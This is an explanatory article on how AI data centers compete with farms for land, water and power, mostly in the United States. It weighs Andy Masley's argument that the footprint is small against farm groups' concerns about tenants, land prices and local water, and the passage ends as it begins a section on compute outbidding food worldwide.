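# Competition between AI infrastructure and food systems for land, water and power

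## What data centers and farms each take from land, water and the grid

AI infrastructure and food systems compete for land, fresh water and electricity. Farming is by far the older and larger user of land and water. Data centers are buildings or campuses of servers that store data and run computation, including the training and use of AI models. Developers have begun to build them in farm country, and people there and elsewhere ask whether this will reduce the food supply, raise food prices or make farmers poorer. The United States has more data centers than any other country, and most of the measurements come from there.

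### Why AI has made data centers bigger

Video streaming, card payments and chatbots all run in data centers. Most data centers were small and served one organization until the early 2000s, when cloud computing let organizations rent capacity in large off-site facilities (Cooley and Shimabuku 2026, *How Much Water Do Data Centers Use?*). The first "hyperscale" data center opened in Oregon in 2006. The term has no standard definition, but it refers to the largest data centers, run by or for the big technology companies. One threshold is 5,000 servers and 10,000 square feet of floor, which is less than a quarter of an acre and far smaller than the campuses now under construction. Hyperscale sites held about 20% of all data center capacity in 2018 and 48% in 2025, and the market analysts Synergy Research Group project 67% by 2031.

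AI has driven much of the recent growth in data centers' electricity use. The chips that train and run AI models draw far more electricity in a given space than ordinary servers do. According to the International Energy Agency's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*, the power density of AI servers rose elevenfold between 2020 and 2025. By 2027 a single rack, a cabinet about the size of a large refrigerator, could draw as much power at its peak as 65 households. Electricity use by AI-focused data centers grew 50% in 2025, against 17% for data centers as a whole. It grew even though the energy needed for any one AI task has been falling at least tenfold a year, because more people use AI and they use it for tasks such as video generation and long agentic work, which can take hundreds or thousands of times the energy of a simple text answer.

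Power is the rate at which a machine uses electricity, measured in megawatts for large users. Energy is power multiplied by time, measured in megawatt-hours. A data center that draws a steady 100 megawatts uses 100 megawatt-hours every hour and 876,000 in a year. Grid engineers size lines, transformers and power plants for the highest demand at any moment, while fuel bills depend on total energy use. An irrigation pump that runs for a few weeks in summer uses little energy over the year but needs its full power in July, so a user with a small annual total can still take up all of a local substation's capacity.

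Data centers worldwide used about 485 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2025, an average load of about 55 gigawatts. In April 2026 the IEA expected them to use 950 terawatt-hours by 2030, around 3% of world electricity demand. Its *World Energy Outlook* of November 2026 projects roughly 1,000 under governments' stated policies, according to Euronews' *Data centre energy demand could double by 2030, IEA warns* (2026). The Star's *AI surge to double data centre electricity demand by 2030* (2025) reported an earlier IEA projection of 945 terawatt-hours, slightly more than Japan's entire electricity consumption, and said the United States, Europe and China account for about 85% of data center use.

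Data centers used 4.4% of US electricity in 2023, but their share is larger where they are concentrated. In Virginia it was nearly 26% that year. *Small Bottle, Big Pipe* (Han, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites a forecast of 6.7% to 12.0% of US electricity for 2028.

Cooley and Shimabuku write that developers choose sites based on the availability and cost of electricity and land, taxes and regulation, and fast internet links. A big campus is a group of long, low halls with a substation and backup generators, and sometimes its own power plant. Level ground reduces earth-moving, and cleared ground reduces felling and demolition. On a contiguous tract, the developer doesn't have to bargain with dozens of owners. A high-voltage transmission line nearby can shorten the wait for a grid connection, which has become so long in the United States that some developers plan to burn gas on site. A crop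 field beside a transmission line meets all these conditions. Much of this land may also be prime farmland, a US government soil class for land well suited to crops, whether or not anyone farms it.

### Water, and the choice between two ways of cooling

Published figures for "water use" often mix two quantities. Water withdrawal is all the water a user takes from a river, lake, aquifer or public supply, including what later goes back. Water consumption is the part that does not go back to its source, mostly because it evaporates. Users downstream can reuse only the water that goes back.

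Nearly all the electricity a server uses becomes heat, which the operator has to remove. Evaporative cooling does this by evaporating water. Dry cooling uses fans and chillers and needs little or no water, but it takes more electricity, especially on hot afternoons, when demand on the grid is already highest. Han and colleagues cite a 25–35% reduction in summer peak electricity demand from evaporative cooling at one technology company's new campuses in Louisiana. That figure covers one company in one humid state, and the saving will vary with climate, but in general using less water for cooling means using more electricity, and vice versa. Many US towns cannot supply the water that a large site needs on its hottest days, so operators there have to use dry cooling.

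Dry cooling also moves some of the water use elsewhere. A data center uses water indirectly, away from the site, chiefly because the gas, coal and nuclear plants that generate its electricity need water. Gianluca Guidi and Francesca Dominici of Harvard estimated the operational water use of 472 large US data centers and traced about three quarters of it to power generation, according to the Salata Institute's *Study maps water footprint of AI data centers* (2026). Cooley and Shimabuku found that estimates of indirect consumption ranged across studies from 2.4 to 12 times direct consumption. Much depends on the local grid, because wind and solar power need very little water. The IEA's outlook projects that by 2030 natural gas will supply around 60% of data centers' electricity in the United States, coal nearly half in China, and renewables around 70% in the European Union (Kitson, *CO₂ emissions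 from data centres will rise by 70% by 2030*, 2026).

### What farming takes

Agriculture covers more than a third of the world's land. It took up 4,800 million hectares in 2023, of which about 1,600 million were cropland, according to *Land statistics 2001–2023. Global, regional and country trends* (2025) by the Food and Agriculture Organization of the United Nations (FAO). Most of the rest is pasture. FAO put cropland at 12% of all land in 2021 and permanent meadows and pastures at 25%. In the United States, the Department of Agriculture's 2022 census counted about 880 million acres in farms, some 39% of the country.

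Farming's share of water is larger still. It accounts for 72% of the freshwater that people use worldwide, in the FAO figure that Down To Earth's *Expanding agricultural area no longer viable* reports. For the United States, Medalie, Galanter and colleagues (2025), in *Water Use Across the Conterminous United States, Water Years 2010–20*, modeled the three biggest uses, which together make up about 90% of the country's withdrawals. Their freshwater averages, with the share consumed worked out from them, are these:

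| Use | Withdrawn (million gallons a day) | Consumed (million gallons a day) | Share consumed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Crop irrigation | 105,497 | 75,698 | 72% |
| Power plants | 82,656 | 2,904 | 4% |
| Public supply | 35,440 | 4,219 | 12% |

Irrigation accounts for a little under half of these withdrawals and more than nine tenths of the consumption. Irrigators withdraw about 118 million acre-feet a year. An acre-foot, the unit that western farmers and water agencies use, is enough water to cover an acre to a depth of one foot, or 325,851 gallons.

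A typical large data center consumes about three quarters of the water it withdraws, almost the same fraction as an irrigated field. If a data center takes over a farm's water, gallon for gallon, roughly as much water returns downstream as before. Much less returns if it takes over the water of a town or a power plant, because those consume a smaller share of what they withdraw.

Farms and data centers also get their water differently. Irrigators mostly supply themselves, largely from wells, while data centers mostly buy treated drinking water from a public utility. They may draw on the same aquifer or river through separate systems, which makes the competition harder to see. The largest water use also varies by region. According to the US Geological Survey's *National Water Use*, it is crop irrigation in the West and the High Plains, and power plants in the East and Midwest.

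Farms use electricity to run irrigation pumps, milking machines, milk chillers, grain dryers and cold stores. They also depend on natural gas through fertilizer. Manufacturers use gas as both a hydrogen source and a fuel to make ammonia, the basis of most nitrogen fertilizer. If gas plants supply most of the new electricity for US data centers, data centers and fertilizer makers are bidding for the same gas.

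### The move to the countryside

Until recently, data centers seldom competed with farms because they clustered in and around cities. In *Most new data centers in the U.S. are coming to rural areas*, a Pew Research Center analysis of an industry database, Seets and Radde (2026) found that 87% of operating US data centers are in urban areas, while 67% of planned ones are in rural areas. Three quarters of the planned centers would go to the South and Midwest, and 39% would go to counties that have none today. Illinois, Iowa and Indiana, in the heart of the Corn Belt, had 241 operating data centers and 218 planned ones in February 2026.

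The Pew figures count projects, so a small building counts as much as a giant campus. The planned group includes "land banked" sites, which developers may never build on. The Census Bureau defines "rural" as anywhere outside an urban area, including forest and scrub. The figures therefore show that the industry is moving into rural areas, but not how many acres of cropland it will cover. Some of the destinations are clearly agricultural. In California, Cooley and Shimabuku point to Imperial, Kings and San Joaquin counties, all big farming counties that had no known data centers until recently.

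The evidence is thinner outside the United States. The World Bank's *When the cloud meets a thirsty world* reports that over a third of the world's data center infrastructure is in water-scarce places, where cheap water gives companies little reason to build elsewhere. The report's main concern is countries where digital infrastructure is growing fast and water regulation is weak. It adds that in warm climates, demand for cooling often peaks when other users need the most water.

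### How one use crowds out another

Crowding out happens when one use of a resource reduces another, and it can come about by three routes.

Data centers compete with farms most obviously by taking resources from them. A developer buys a cornfield and builds on it, or buys a farm's water right (a legal entitlement to take a given amount of water for a given use), and the irrigation stops.

Bids from data center companies can also push up land prices and raise rents for tenant farmers, even on fields that no one has built on. How far a price moves depends on elasticity, the percentage by which supply or demand changes when the price changes by one percent. The supply of land hardly responds to price, so extra demand mostly raises the price. The effect on electricity prices is less predictable. The IEA argues that a new load raises them where supply is tight, because someone must pay for new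 plants and lines, but can lower them where there is spare capacity, because more customers then share the fixed costs.

Finally, data centers can use up the capacity to deliver water and power, even where there is plenty of water in the river or fuel at the power plant. When a data center asked for 6 million gallons a day in Newton County, Georgia, a request that could have used up the water system's whole surplus, a representative of the water authority said "we just don't have the water." On the grid, data center operators often ask for bigger connections than they need at first and fill them over several years. Meanwhile, a dairy or packing plant that wants to expand may have to wait because the capacity is reserved, even though nobody is using it yet.

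How far the harm spreads depends on how far the resource can be moved. Moving water over long distances is rarely practical, so a shortage stays within a river basin or a town. Electricity moves across a regional grid. Grain is shipped across oceans, so losing a single field raises the world price only very slightly, and farmers elsewhere plant a little more. Some of them may do so by clearing forest or grassland, which economists call indirect land-use change. Only losses large enough to move the world price noticeably would affect food globally, but a single well, substation or lease can be enough to affect it locally. The world also has less room to make up for lost farmland than it once did. The same FAO report warns that expanding farmland is no longer a viable way to meet demand, while farmers must grow about 50% more food, feed and fiber by 2050 than they did in 2012.

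Writers disagree about which of these effects are worth worrying about. Some argue that data centers use too little land, water and power to threaten the food supply. Others argue that farm communities can lose water, land and affordable power even when national totals barely change. The most far-reaching view is that data centers could one day outbid farms worldwide if computing keeps growing and keeps earning more than crops from the same acre or megawatt.

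## The case that data centers are too small to threaten food

Andy Masley, who has headed an effective altruism organization in Washington, D.C., makes the fullest case that data centers are no threat to food. He became known in 2025 for checking the water figures in popular writing about AI. He found that Karen Hao's book *Empire of AI* overstated the water needs of a proposed data center near Santiago, Chile, about a thousandfold because of a unit error (Undark, 2025). Hao thanked him for the correction. He then wrote an essay about land, which the software developer Simon Willison (2026) had quoted by May 4, 2026.

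He argues that data centers take up a trivial share of American land and that the country farms far more land than it needs. In his view, the choice between a crop and a data center arises only on particular tracts, and when a farmer sells one for ten times its value as a farm, both buyer and seller benefit. He doesn't think data centers belong everywhere, and he accepts that companies have built some too close to people's homes.

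### How small the share is

Masley estimates that all US data centers will occupy about 1,400 square miles by 2028, equal to 0.3% of the country's prime farmland. Their buildings would cover only about 25 of those square miles. The percentage is right. He counts 23% of non-federal rural land as prime farmland, and the Farmland Information Center's *2022 National Resources Inventory* (2026) puts non-federal rural land at 1,366 million acres. That makes about 491,000 square miles of prime farmland, of which 1,400 is 0.29%. The same area is 0.25% of the 364 million acres of actual cropland.

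The figure of 1,400 square miles is less reliable, though the error seems to overstate land use and so weaken his own argument. In a footnote, he derives it from a forecast of 85 gigawatts of data center capacity in 2030, not 2028. He starts with about 300,000 acres for today's 40 gigawatts and adds 1,500 to 3,000 acres for each new gigawatt. Those inputs give at most 435,000 acres, or 680 square miles, but he gets 600,000 to 1,000,000 acres and doesn't explain the gap. He points out that nobody keeps a national count of data center acreage, so 1,400 looks like a generous guess.

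If all the land for data centers came out of average corn land, the country would lose about 1.2% of its corn crop, by Masley's figures. That assumption overstates the loss, since most existing sites are small urban parcels. Corn yields were 186.5 bushels an acre in 2025 and rise by about 1.9 bushels a year, so a little more than one year of ordinary yield growth would make up the loss.

Masley's *The AI Water Issue Is Fake* estimates that US data centers consumed 200 to 250 million gallons of water a day in 2023, about 0.2% of the national total. Only 50 million gallons of that evaporated at the sites, and power plants accounted for the rest.

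*Data Centers Use Less Water Than Almond Farms* (2026), published in the libertarian magazine Reason, compares the 4.2 billion gallons a day used by California's almond farms with 46 million for data centers, a ratio of about 90 to 1. The 46 million is close to Masley's figure for water used on site. Including the water used by power plants lowers the ratio to about 19 to 1.

The industry also cites a higher number than Reason's. *Data Centers and Water Use*, a fact sheet from the Data Center Coalition, a trade association, gives an estimate of 39 billion gallons for 2025, or 107 million a day, and adds that American utilities lose 2,500 billion gallons a year through leaks. The Coalition is hardly an independent source, and its fact sheet links to Masley's blog for the 0.2% figure.

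Almonds still use far more water than data centers on any of these counts, but it is less clear what follows from that. Reason repeats a jibe that nobody protests against almond farms, but some opponents of data centers do object to thirsty crops. *Colorado River Water Should Not Go to Water-Intensive Data Centers*, by the campaign group Food & Water Watch, calls for a moratorium on data centers in California and also criticizes the state's alfalfa farms, which the group estimates consumed 538 billion gallons of water in 2025. In a dry basin, a very large existing user also leaves less water for a new one.

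### How much farmland is spare

Losing even a little farmland could hurt if the country needed all of it, so the case depends heavily on Masley's claim that it doesn't. His main evidence is the ethanol mandate, the federal rule that makes fuel suppliers blend biofuel into gasoline. Corn for ethanol takes up about 30 million acres, roughly 1.5% of the contiguous states, and he would rather see much of that land left unplanted.

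He also cites the Conservation Reserve Program, through which the government pays landowners about $1.85 billion a year to keep some 40,000 square miles idle. Total farmland shrank from 945 million acres in 2000 to 876 million in 2024, while output rose. The United States exports about a fifth of its food production by value, and 30 to 40% of its food supply goes uneaten. He estimates that cutting that waste by 1% would free enough land for about three years of data center construction.

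These totals are roughly right, but each takes in land that still feeds people or that nobody has built on. Narrower versions look like this:

| Comparison | Masley's figure (square miles) | Narrower figure (square miles) | Narrower figure as a multiple of 1,400 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Corn for ethanol | 47,000 | 33,000, after a 30% credit for livestock feed | 23 |
| Conservation Reserve | 40,000 | 24,900, without the grazing land | 18 |
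| Farmland lost since 2000 | 108,000 | 13,400 of farm and ranch land that builders took, 2002–2022 | 10 |

Ethanol mills turn part of each bushel into animal feed. The US Department of Agriculture's *Grain Crushings and Co-Products Production 2025 Summary* (2026) records 21.6 million tons of dried distillers grains in 2025, in addition to the wet kinds. Masley uses the same 30% credit in a footnote about energy.

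His Conservation Reserve total matches the 26.2 million acres in USDA's *Conservation Reserve Program Monthly Summary* (2026). But 10.3 million of those acres are grasslands, where owners can continue most grazing and haying (USDA 2026). USDA describes enrolled cropland as "unproductive or marginal," and some of the program's land is wetland or strips along streams. Much of the land can still return to use. General enrollment fell from 16 million to 10 million acres between 2017 and 2022, and according to USDA's *2022 National Resources Inventory Summary Report* (2025), more than half of the acreage that left became cropland.

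USDA's *Farms and Land in Farms 2025 Summary* (2026) confirms the figure of 876 million acres of farmland for 2024 and gives 874 million for 2025, a one-year drop nearly three times as large as Masley's estimate of the entire data center footprint. But Masley is wrong to describe the whole decline in farmland as land that farmers sold. "Land in farms" includes pasture, some woodland and the Conservation Reserve, as AgriNews' *‘I’ states farmland acres fall* (2026) notes, and cropland hardly changed between 2017 and 2022.

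The growth rates in USDA's *Agricultural Productivity in the United States* compound to a rise of about 28% in farm output between 2000 and 2023. Crop output rose about 14%, nearly all of it after 2019, and fell slightly between 2007 and 2019. Masley projects corn yields along a straight line to about 230 bushels an acre in 2050. That is reasonable for corn, but total crop output has been much less steady.

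### One field at a time

Opponents of data centers often say that people can't eat AI. Masley replies that this confuses the total value of food with the value of one more field. Food as a whole is worth almost anything because people die without it, but a single hay field is worth only what its hay brings in. If the field closes, the buyer can get hay elsewhere at nearly the same price, so the only sensible question is whether the land would be worth more in another use.

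Masley's usual example is Loudoun County, Virginia, where data centers take up 3% of the land and supply 38% of the county's general fund revenue. Reason's answer to the same slogan is that nobody can eat an oil rig or a suspension bridge either. That is true, but unlike Masley's argument, it gives no way to rank such structures against crops.

Sellers can gain a lot. An 86-year-old Pennsylvania farmer, Mervin Raudabaugh, refused an offer of $60,000 an acre, more than $15 million in a package with his neighbors. He then sold the development rights to a conservation trust for just under $2 million so that the land would stay in farming. (Masley gives the refused offer as $58 million, which doesn't match the article he quotes.) Social media users called Raudabaugh a hero. Masley compares farmers who accept such offers to the Vermont families who sold their poor hill farms and let the trees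 return.

The money from a data center land sale goes to whoever owns the land at the time, who isn't always a farmer. According to Axios' *The data center era that's reshaping America* (2026), Amazon paid $700 million for 188 acres in northern Virginia that a homebuilder had assembled for $51 million. Rising land prices hurt young farmers who want to buy. Masley calls this a real problem, but one that comes with making any place more desirable. He also notes that some states protect farmers who stay against higher tax bills. Indiana taxes farmland on what the soil can produce, at a base rate of $2,120 an acre for 2026, regardless of what a developer might pay for it.

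The comparison with Vermont is imperfect because trees are much easier to clear than a data center. According to the Farmland Information Center, builders developed nearly 49 million acres of US rural land between 1982 and 2022, while only about 1 million acres of developed land went back to other uses. The Arkansas Farm Bureau's *Ground Shift* makes the same point about permanence, though it accepts that the country faces no "sudden farmland cliff." The price of a field today reflects what buyers expect food to be worth, and if they are wrong, a sale to a developer is hard to undo.

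Masley fairly replies that in most forecasts the United States will have as much land suitable for crops in 2100 as it has now, or slightly more, though 100 to 300 miles further north. With that much land, the country can absorb some irreversible mistakes.

### Power plants, single aquifers and food importers

Masley's arithmetic is weakest on electricity. He allows at most 1,000 square miles for the power plants that serve data centers, which brings his combined maximum to 2,400 square miles, or 5% of the ethanol land. But he had just calculated that running data centers entirely on solar power would take 2,500 to 5,000 square miles. Using that range, the total would be 3,900 to 6,400 square miles, or 8 to 14% of the ethanol land.

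Masley doesn't derive the 1,000. It would fit a mix with a fifth to two fifths of the power from solar and most of the rest from gas, since gas plants for the whole load would need at most 40 square miles. That forecast is defensible, and the IEA also expects gas to dominate in the United States. But Masley says he would almost always rather use more land than emit more carbon, so his low total depends on a mix he doesn't want. He also leaves out transmission lines, and he concedes that utilities' power to force a route through private property is a real problem. Still, even 6,400 square miles is only 1.1% of US cropland, and developers can put solar panels on other land.

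National averages have a different fault: they combine wet places with dry ones. Google's data centers in The Dalles, Oregon, a city of 16,000, consumed 355 million gallons in 2021, about a quarter of the city's water use that year, according to Fortune (2026). That is less than a hundred-thousandth of national consumption. Axios calls data centers' water use "a rounding error nationally" but still expects outsized effects on some local watersheds. The Chilean project that made Masley well known is also large relative to local water use. In the interview *Data Centers Are Fine, Actually*, Bateman and Masley (2026) go through the corrected calculation, in which the data center still uses 10 to 20% as much water as a city of 88,000 people.

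Masley answers that data centers behave like any other industry, and that a town should weigh their water use against the taxes they pay. He says Google's fees paid for essential upgrades to the water system in The Dalles. He has found only one place, Newton County, Georgia, where a data center helped raise water costs, and it was one of several causes there. Where water is scarce, he would let data centers bid against other businesses for it.

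Bidding works fairly well where somebody owns the water and can refuse to sell, but badly where many users pump from one aquifer, because a farmer whose well drops isn't paid for the loss. Annual totals can also hide shortages at the summer peak.

The spare land in this argument is all in the United States, and Masley says he doesn't know the situation in many other countries. The United States exported $176 billion of farm products in 2024. Surplus American grain is part of the food supply of the countries that buy it, and they would feel a shortfall before most Americans did.

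Masley says the most serious response to his case is a version of this objection, in which climate change ruins farmland elsewhere and the world needs more from American fields. He answers that ending industrial animal farming would free 141,000 to 289,000 square miles of US cropland, at least a hundred times what data centers would take. But that land becomes available only if Americans change their diet, and the ethanol land only if Congress changes the mandate. Much of his essay explains why politicians won't oppose farmers on such issues. The Conservation Reserve is smaller, but some of its land has already returned to crops, even though its contracts run for 10 to 15 years.

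At the scale he forecasts, importers have little to fear, since even in the worst case data centers would displace about 1% of one country's corn. They would have to occupy more than thirty times as much land to match corn ethanol. If they did, the comparison would reassure importers only if the ethanol boom had not affected food prices.

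## The case that farm communities lose even when national totals are small

Zippy Duvall, president of the American Farm Bureau Federation, the country's largest farm organization, accepts in *Balancing Growth and the Future of Farmland* that a data center may take up only a small piece of America's land. But he writes that the piece is "not small to the farmers and ranchers already competing for limited space." Many of those farmers rent their fields. When a landlord sells one, the tenant loses the land and gets none of the money, even if the national harvest barely changes.

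### What farm groups and campaigners want

In January 2026 the Farm Bureau's 333 delegates voted to support "responsible development" of data centers, with respect for private property rights, according to Sloup, in *IFB policy submittals adopted by AFBF*. They also asked for safeguards for farm water, priority for homes and farms over data centers when electricity is short, and large-load tariffs, which are special electricity terms meant to make very large customers pay the cost of serving them. One delegate called data centers a "necessary evil." *Balancing Data Center Growth with American Agriculture*, by Farm Bureau staff members Higgins and Nelson, urges developers to use previously developed sites first and to disclose their water use, but leaves the final decision on any sale to the landowner.

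Indiana's delegates adopted much the same position in August (AgriNews 2026, *INFB sets 2027 policy priorities*). Pennsylvania's bureau went further a month later and called for a temporary moratorium on large projects, to study their effects on farmland and rural communities (Partsch 2026, *Pennsylvania Farm Bureau calls for data center moratorium*). *PA Farm Bureau Wants a Data Center Pause. We Respectfully Dissent* (2026) opposed the moratorium, although the gas industry newsletter that published it normally supports the bureau for defending property rights.

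Food & Water Watch was the first organization to call for a nationwide moratorium on data centers, in October 2025, according to its *PA Sen. Muth Introduces Comprehensive Bipartisan Data Center Moratorium* (2026), and it has endorsed a Pennsylvania bill for a three-year pause. Its *The AI Data Center Boom Is Coming for Farmers* (2026) presents data centers as the latest setback for small farms in a country that lost more than 15,000 farms in 2025 while the number of its largest farms grew. That decline began long before the AI boom, so data centers could at most speed it up.

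Better siting and fair payment would meet most of the Farm Bureau's objections but would not satisfy Food & Water Watch, which also objects to the climate and air pollution data centers cause. Farmers are split. The Texas Farmers' Union has called for an "immediate halt" to construction, while Chris Grotegut, a rancher in Hereford, Texas, told The Texas Tribune (2026) that he isn't worried about the Google project planned there, because the company will depend on the same water as everyone else.

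### The tenant in Haskell

Cheyenne Buerger grows cotton, wheat and milo near Stamford, Texas, on 6,000 acres that his family has farmed for more than a century. He also rented land near Haskell, until his landlord sold 600 acres to a third party for a Google data center. He was first told to leave immediately, then given 60 days to finish his crop after he explained that it was already in the ground. His farm is about four miles from the site, and he told the Tribune that construction trucks have damaged the roads he uses to move equipment and that lights shine through his window all night.

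Buerger lost roughly a tenth of the land he worked, a serious but not ruinous loss. A farmer who rented all his land would have been out of business. Even Buerger must still pay for machinery and labor sized for the larger farm, with fewer acres to spread the cost over.

Many farmers are exposed to the same risk. Duvall writes that tenants work nearly 40% of US agricultural land and that nearly four out of five rented acres belong to landlords who don't farm, so a little under a third of the country's farmland belongs to people who could sell it without giving up a livelihood. Some tenants rent from companies, as in Montour County, Pennsylvania, where farmers leased land from Talen Energy. Talen proposed rezoning 800 acres and would have ended their leases, but the county commissioners unanimously rejected the rezoning.

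Duvall points out that a field may move between crops, pasture and conservation as markets change, and a tenant who loses it may be able to rent it again later. But almost no developed land goes back to farming, so a tenant who loses a field to a data center has to find another one.

Masley is right that both buyer and seller gain when a field sells for many times its farm value, but the tenant who farms it is not a party to the sale.

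### Higher prices on fields that nobody builds on

Farmers cannot outbid a data center company because land is a small part of what the company spends. Higgins and Nelson put the construction cost of a typical 250-megawatt facility at $2.3 billion to $3.8 billion. *Rural Americans are Concerned About the Impact of Data Centers* (White, Low and colleagues, 2026) reports that AI data centers need 500 to 800 acres. *This Land Is Their Land* (Nargi, 2026) reports that farmland in one part of Indiana sold for about $15,000 an acre before developers arrived, and that a campaigner there has heard of offers as high as $90,000. On an 800-acre site, paying $90,000 an acre instead of $15,000 adds $60 million, or about 2% to 3% of the construction cost.

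Higgins and Nelson argue that such offers affect land that no developer ever buys. Once a county has rezoned some farmland for industry, or looks likely to, buyers start to pay for the chance that other fields will follow. A rough formula for the price of an acre is

price = (1 − *p*) × farm value + *p* × developer's price,

where *p* is the chance of a sale to a developer. Suppose that the farm value is $15,000, that a developer would pay $60,000, and that *p* is one in twenty. The price rises to $17,250, an increase of 15%, although nineteen of every twenty such fields will stay in crops.

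Sellers near Haskell are already trying to charge for that chance. AcreValue's *Land for Sale* (2026) lists 183 acres of mesquite pasture at $2,745,000, or $15,000 an acre, the same price as that Indiana cropland. The description mentions the nearby Google site and suggests the tract for "future AI infrastructure." This is only an asking price, which a buyer may never pay.

Higgins and Nelson say that speculation raises both purchase prices and rents, but their argument about rents is weaker. A tenant can pay only what this year's crop will earn, and a possible sale in 2030 doesn't make the crop more valuable. Rents could still rise near a large site if farmers who lost fields to it bid against each other for the remaining ones. Speculation is more likely to shorten leases, since a landlord who hopes for a developer's offer has little reason to sign for five years.

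Other outsiders are bidding for farmland too. Kiley Blalock, an Indiana farmer Nargi interviewed, said private equity firms were buying there above the market price before data center companies arrived. Fortune (2026) describes wealthy Americans buying farmland as an investment, and Gibbons (2026), writing with Dena Hoff in *Data Centers Aren’t the Only Threat to Farmland*, blames both tech and finance firms. A rise in land prices near a proposed data center may therefore have several causes.

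The Farm Bureau analysts add that a sale in one county can raise prices in another. Section 1031 of the US tax code lets owners of business or investment land defer capital gains tax by exchanging it for similar property. They have 45 days to identify the replacement and 180 days to complete the exchange, so sellers with a lot of money have to buy quickly. A farmer who sells 500 acres at $60,000 an acre has $30 million, enough for 2,000 acres at $15,000. If the farmer paid the top federal capital gains rate of 20% instead, the remaining money would buy about 1,600 acres. Most of the extra buying power comes from the developer's price, but the tax rule adds to it and gives the seller a reason to reinvest in land.

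The effect on national farmland prices is probably small. Masley's inputs imply at most 135,000 acres of new data center sites by 2030. If all of that were farmland sold at $60,000 an acre, and every seller reinvested all the proceeds in farmland at $15,000 an acre, they would buy 540,000 acres. Food & Water Watch says only 2.5% of farmland will come up for sale over the next five years, which is about 22 million acres, so these sellers would buy about one acre in forty, or more if they bought where land is cheaper. Several such buyers looking in one county could still move prices there. Higgins and Nelson don't measure the effect and say only that the exchanges are "potentially" driving up values.

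### Small counties and large companies

A developer that can easily afford to pay more for land has good reason to hide it. Many sellers sign nondisclosure agreements, and an organizer at Citizens Action Coalition, an Indiana environmental group, told Nargi that companies don't want sellers to find out that the next project is paying double. Officials sign them too. In Wolcott, Indiana, a town of 952 people, the farmer Bart Snyder sued local officials who had approved rezoning farmland for a 330-acre Amazon site, all of whom had signed nondisclosure agreements.

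White and colleagues, agricultural economists at the University of Illinois and Purdue University, write that large companies bring specialized lawyers, engineers and financial analysts, while many rural communities rely on volunteer mayors or part-time officials. In August 2026, Pennsylvania's governor, Josh Shapiro, accused developers of "predatory" behavior toward local communities in an executive order that did not impose a moratorium (WHYY 2026, *Pennsylvania Gov. Shapiro signs wide-ranging executive order reining in data center development*). In Texas, the complaint is that officials have too little power. The state's agriculture commissioner, Sid Miller, said there are "no guardrails of any kind" (quoted in Farm Policy News 2026, *Farmers Increasingly Rejecting Data Center Bids for Land*).

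Local governments that do control zoning can refuse projects, and some have. Hanover County, Virginia, voted against rezoning land for a 430-acre data center, and Kosciusko County, Indiana, unanimously rejected another proposal. Pittsylvania County, Virginia, fought off a 1,000-acre project with help from the Southern Environmental Law Center. Small counties are probably at a greater disadvantage when they want a project and must negotiate terms, because they don't know how much the company would pay. One Michigan township did well. Nargi reports that a data center there will pay an estimated $8.1 million a year in school taxes and $14 million into a farmland preservation trust. Nobody seems to have compared such agreements systematically, so the evidence of unequal bargaining is mostly individual cases.

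### What rural people worry about most

White and colleagues also surveyed about 1,000 US adults online in February 2026, asking how worried they were, from 1 (not at all) to 7 (extremely), that AI would lead to three outcomes. The average was 5.17 for the effect of data centers on electricity costs, 4.77 for overuse of water and 4.56 for data centers on agricultural land.

Rural respondents worried more than urban and suburban ones about electricity costs and farmland. Their average rating for electricity costs was 5.41, and more than half gave a 6 or 7. Average worry about water did not differ significantly between the groups.

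The survey's sample matched the country by age, income, gender and region, but overrepresented college graduates (43.7%, against 35.7% nationally). Most rural residents aren't farmers, and the survey measures worry rather than harm. Still, the results suggest that many rural people care more about their power bills than about the loss of fields. Farm Action's *Data Center Boom Leaves Rural America Shouldering the Costs* links the two concerns, since farmers who irrigate crops or dry grain can't stop using electricity when the price rises.

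### Who gains when land prices rise

The main objection is that rising land values make rural people richer, and some do gain. To see which ones, suppose a developer buys one 500-acre tract for $60,000 an acre in a county where farmland was worth $15,000, and hope of more sales raises the price of other land to $17,250, as in the calculation above.

| Person | Effect, before tax |
| --- | --- |
| Retiring landlord who sells the 500 acres | Gains $22.5 million over the farm value |
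| Tenant on those 500 acres | Loses the lease and gets none of the sale price |
| Owner-farmer nearby who keeps 500 acres | Gains $1.1 million on paper |
| New farmer who wants to buy 160 acres | Pays $360,000 more |

The retiring landlord gains the most, and the money may matter a lot to someone with few other savings. Nargi notes that much of a farmer's net worth can be tied up in land, so retiring may mean selling it. In other cases heirs collect the money. In Henry County, Indiana, the previous owner's non-farming heirs sold a farm where a 585-acre data center is now planned. Blalock, whose family owns land next to the site, is fighting the project. If heirs live elsewhere, most of the money leaves the county.

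An owner-farmer who stays is richer on paper and can borrow more against the land. Buerger's family may be in this position, since the Tribune counts its 6,000 acres separately from the land he rented. But a farmer who owns 500 acres and hopes to buy another 500 is no better off in this example, because the new land costs $1.1 million more. That farmer also has to live next to the data center and perhaps a power line. According to AgWeb's *Land Rush*, utilities can take land for lines that serve data centers, although the data center companies themselves cannot. Blalock says high land prices also leave farmers struggling to pay their taxes, but Indiana taxes farmland based on what the soil can produce, which should limit that problem.

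New farmers who don't expect to inherit land lose out. Jeff Tkach, head of the Rodale Institute, a Pennsylvania organization that promotes organic farming, told Food Tank that beginning farmers already struggle to find land after their training (*Data Centers Want Pennsylvania’s Farmland. This Bill Could Protect It*, 2026).

The landlord in this example could easily afford to compensate the tenant. If the tenant cleared $100 an acre, the loss would be $50,000 a year, or $1 million over 20 years, which is less than 5% of the landlord's gain. The sale could make the county richer and still leave the tenant worse off, unless the lease or the law required the landlord or developer to compensate the tenant. Nate Sheets, the Republican candidate for Texas agriculture commissioner in 2026, wanted data center companies to put money into water and land funds. Such funds might help farming in general,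 but not necessarily the people who had lost their leases.

A Republican proposal in Pennsylvania would instead block farmers from selling land to data centers, according to Keystone Newsroom's *PA GOP proposal would block farmers from selling land to data centers*. That would protect tenants and new farmers but hurt owners who had counted on a sale to pay for their retirement.

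## The case that compute could outbid food worldwide

Cheyenne Buerger lost his rented land near Haskell because someone else would pay more for it. Some economists and AI researchers worry that something similar could eventually happen to most people. They reason that land and energy are limited and go to whoever pays the most, and that an acre of servers earns far more than an acre of crops. If demand for compute keeps growing and most people's incomes don't keep up, those people could be unable to afford food, even in a much richer world. None of these writers claims this is happening now.

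### Why wages could fall when land is scarce

The economists Korinek and Stiglitz (2017), in *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications for Income Distribution and Unemployment*, built a simple model in which machines can do any work that people do. Output, *Y*, depends on capital, *K*, and on labor. People supply an amount *H* of that labor and machines an amount *M*, and the model simply adds the two together:

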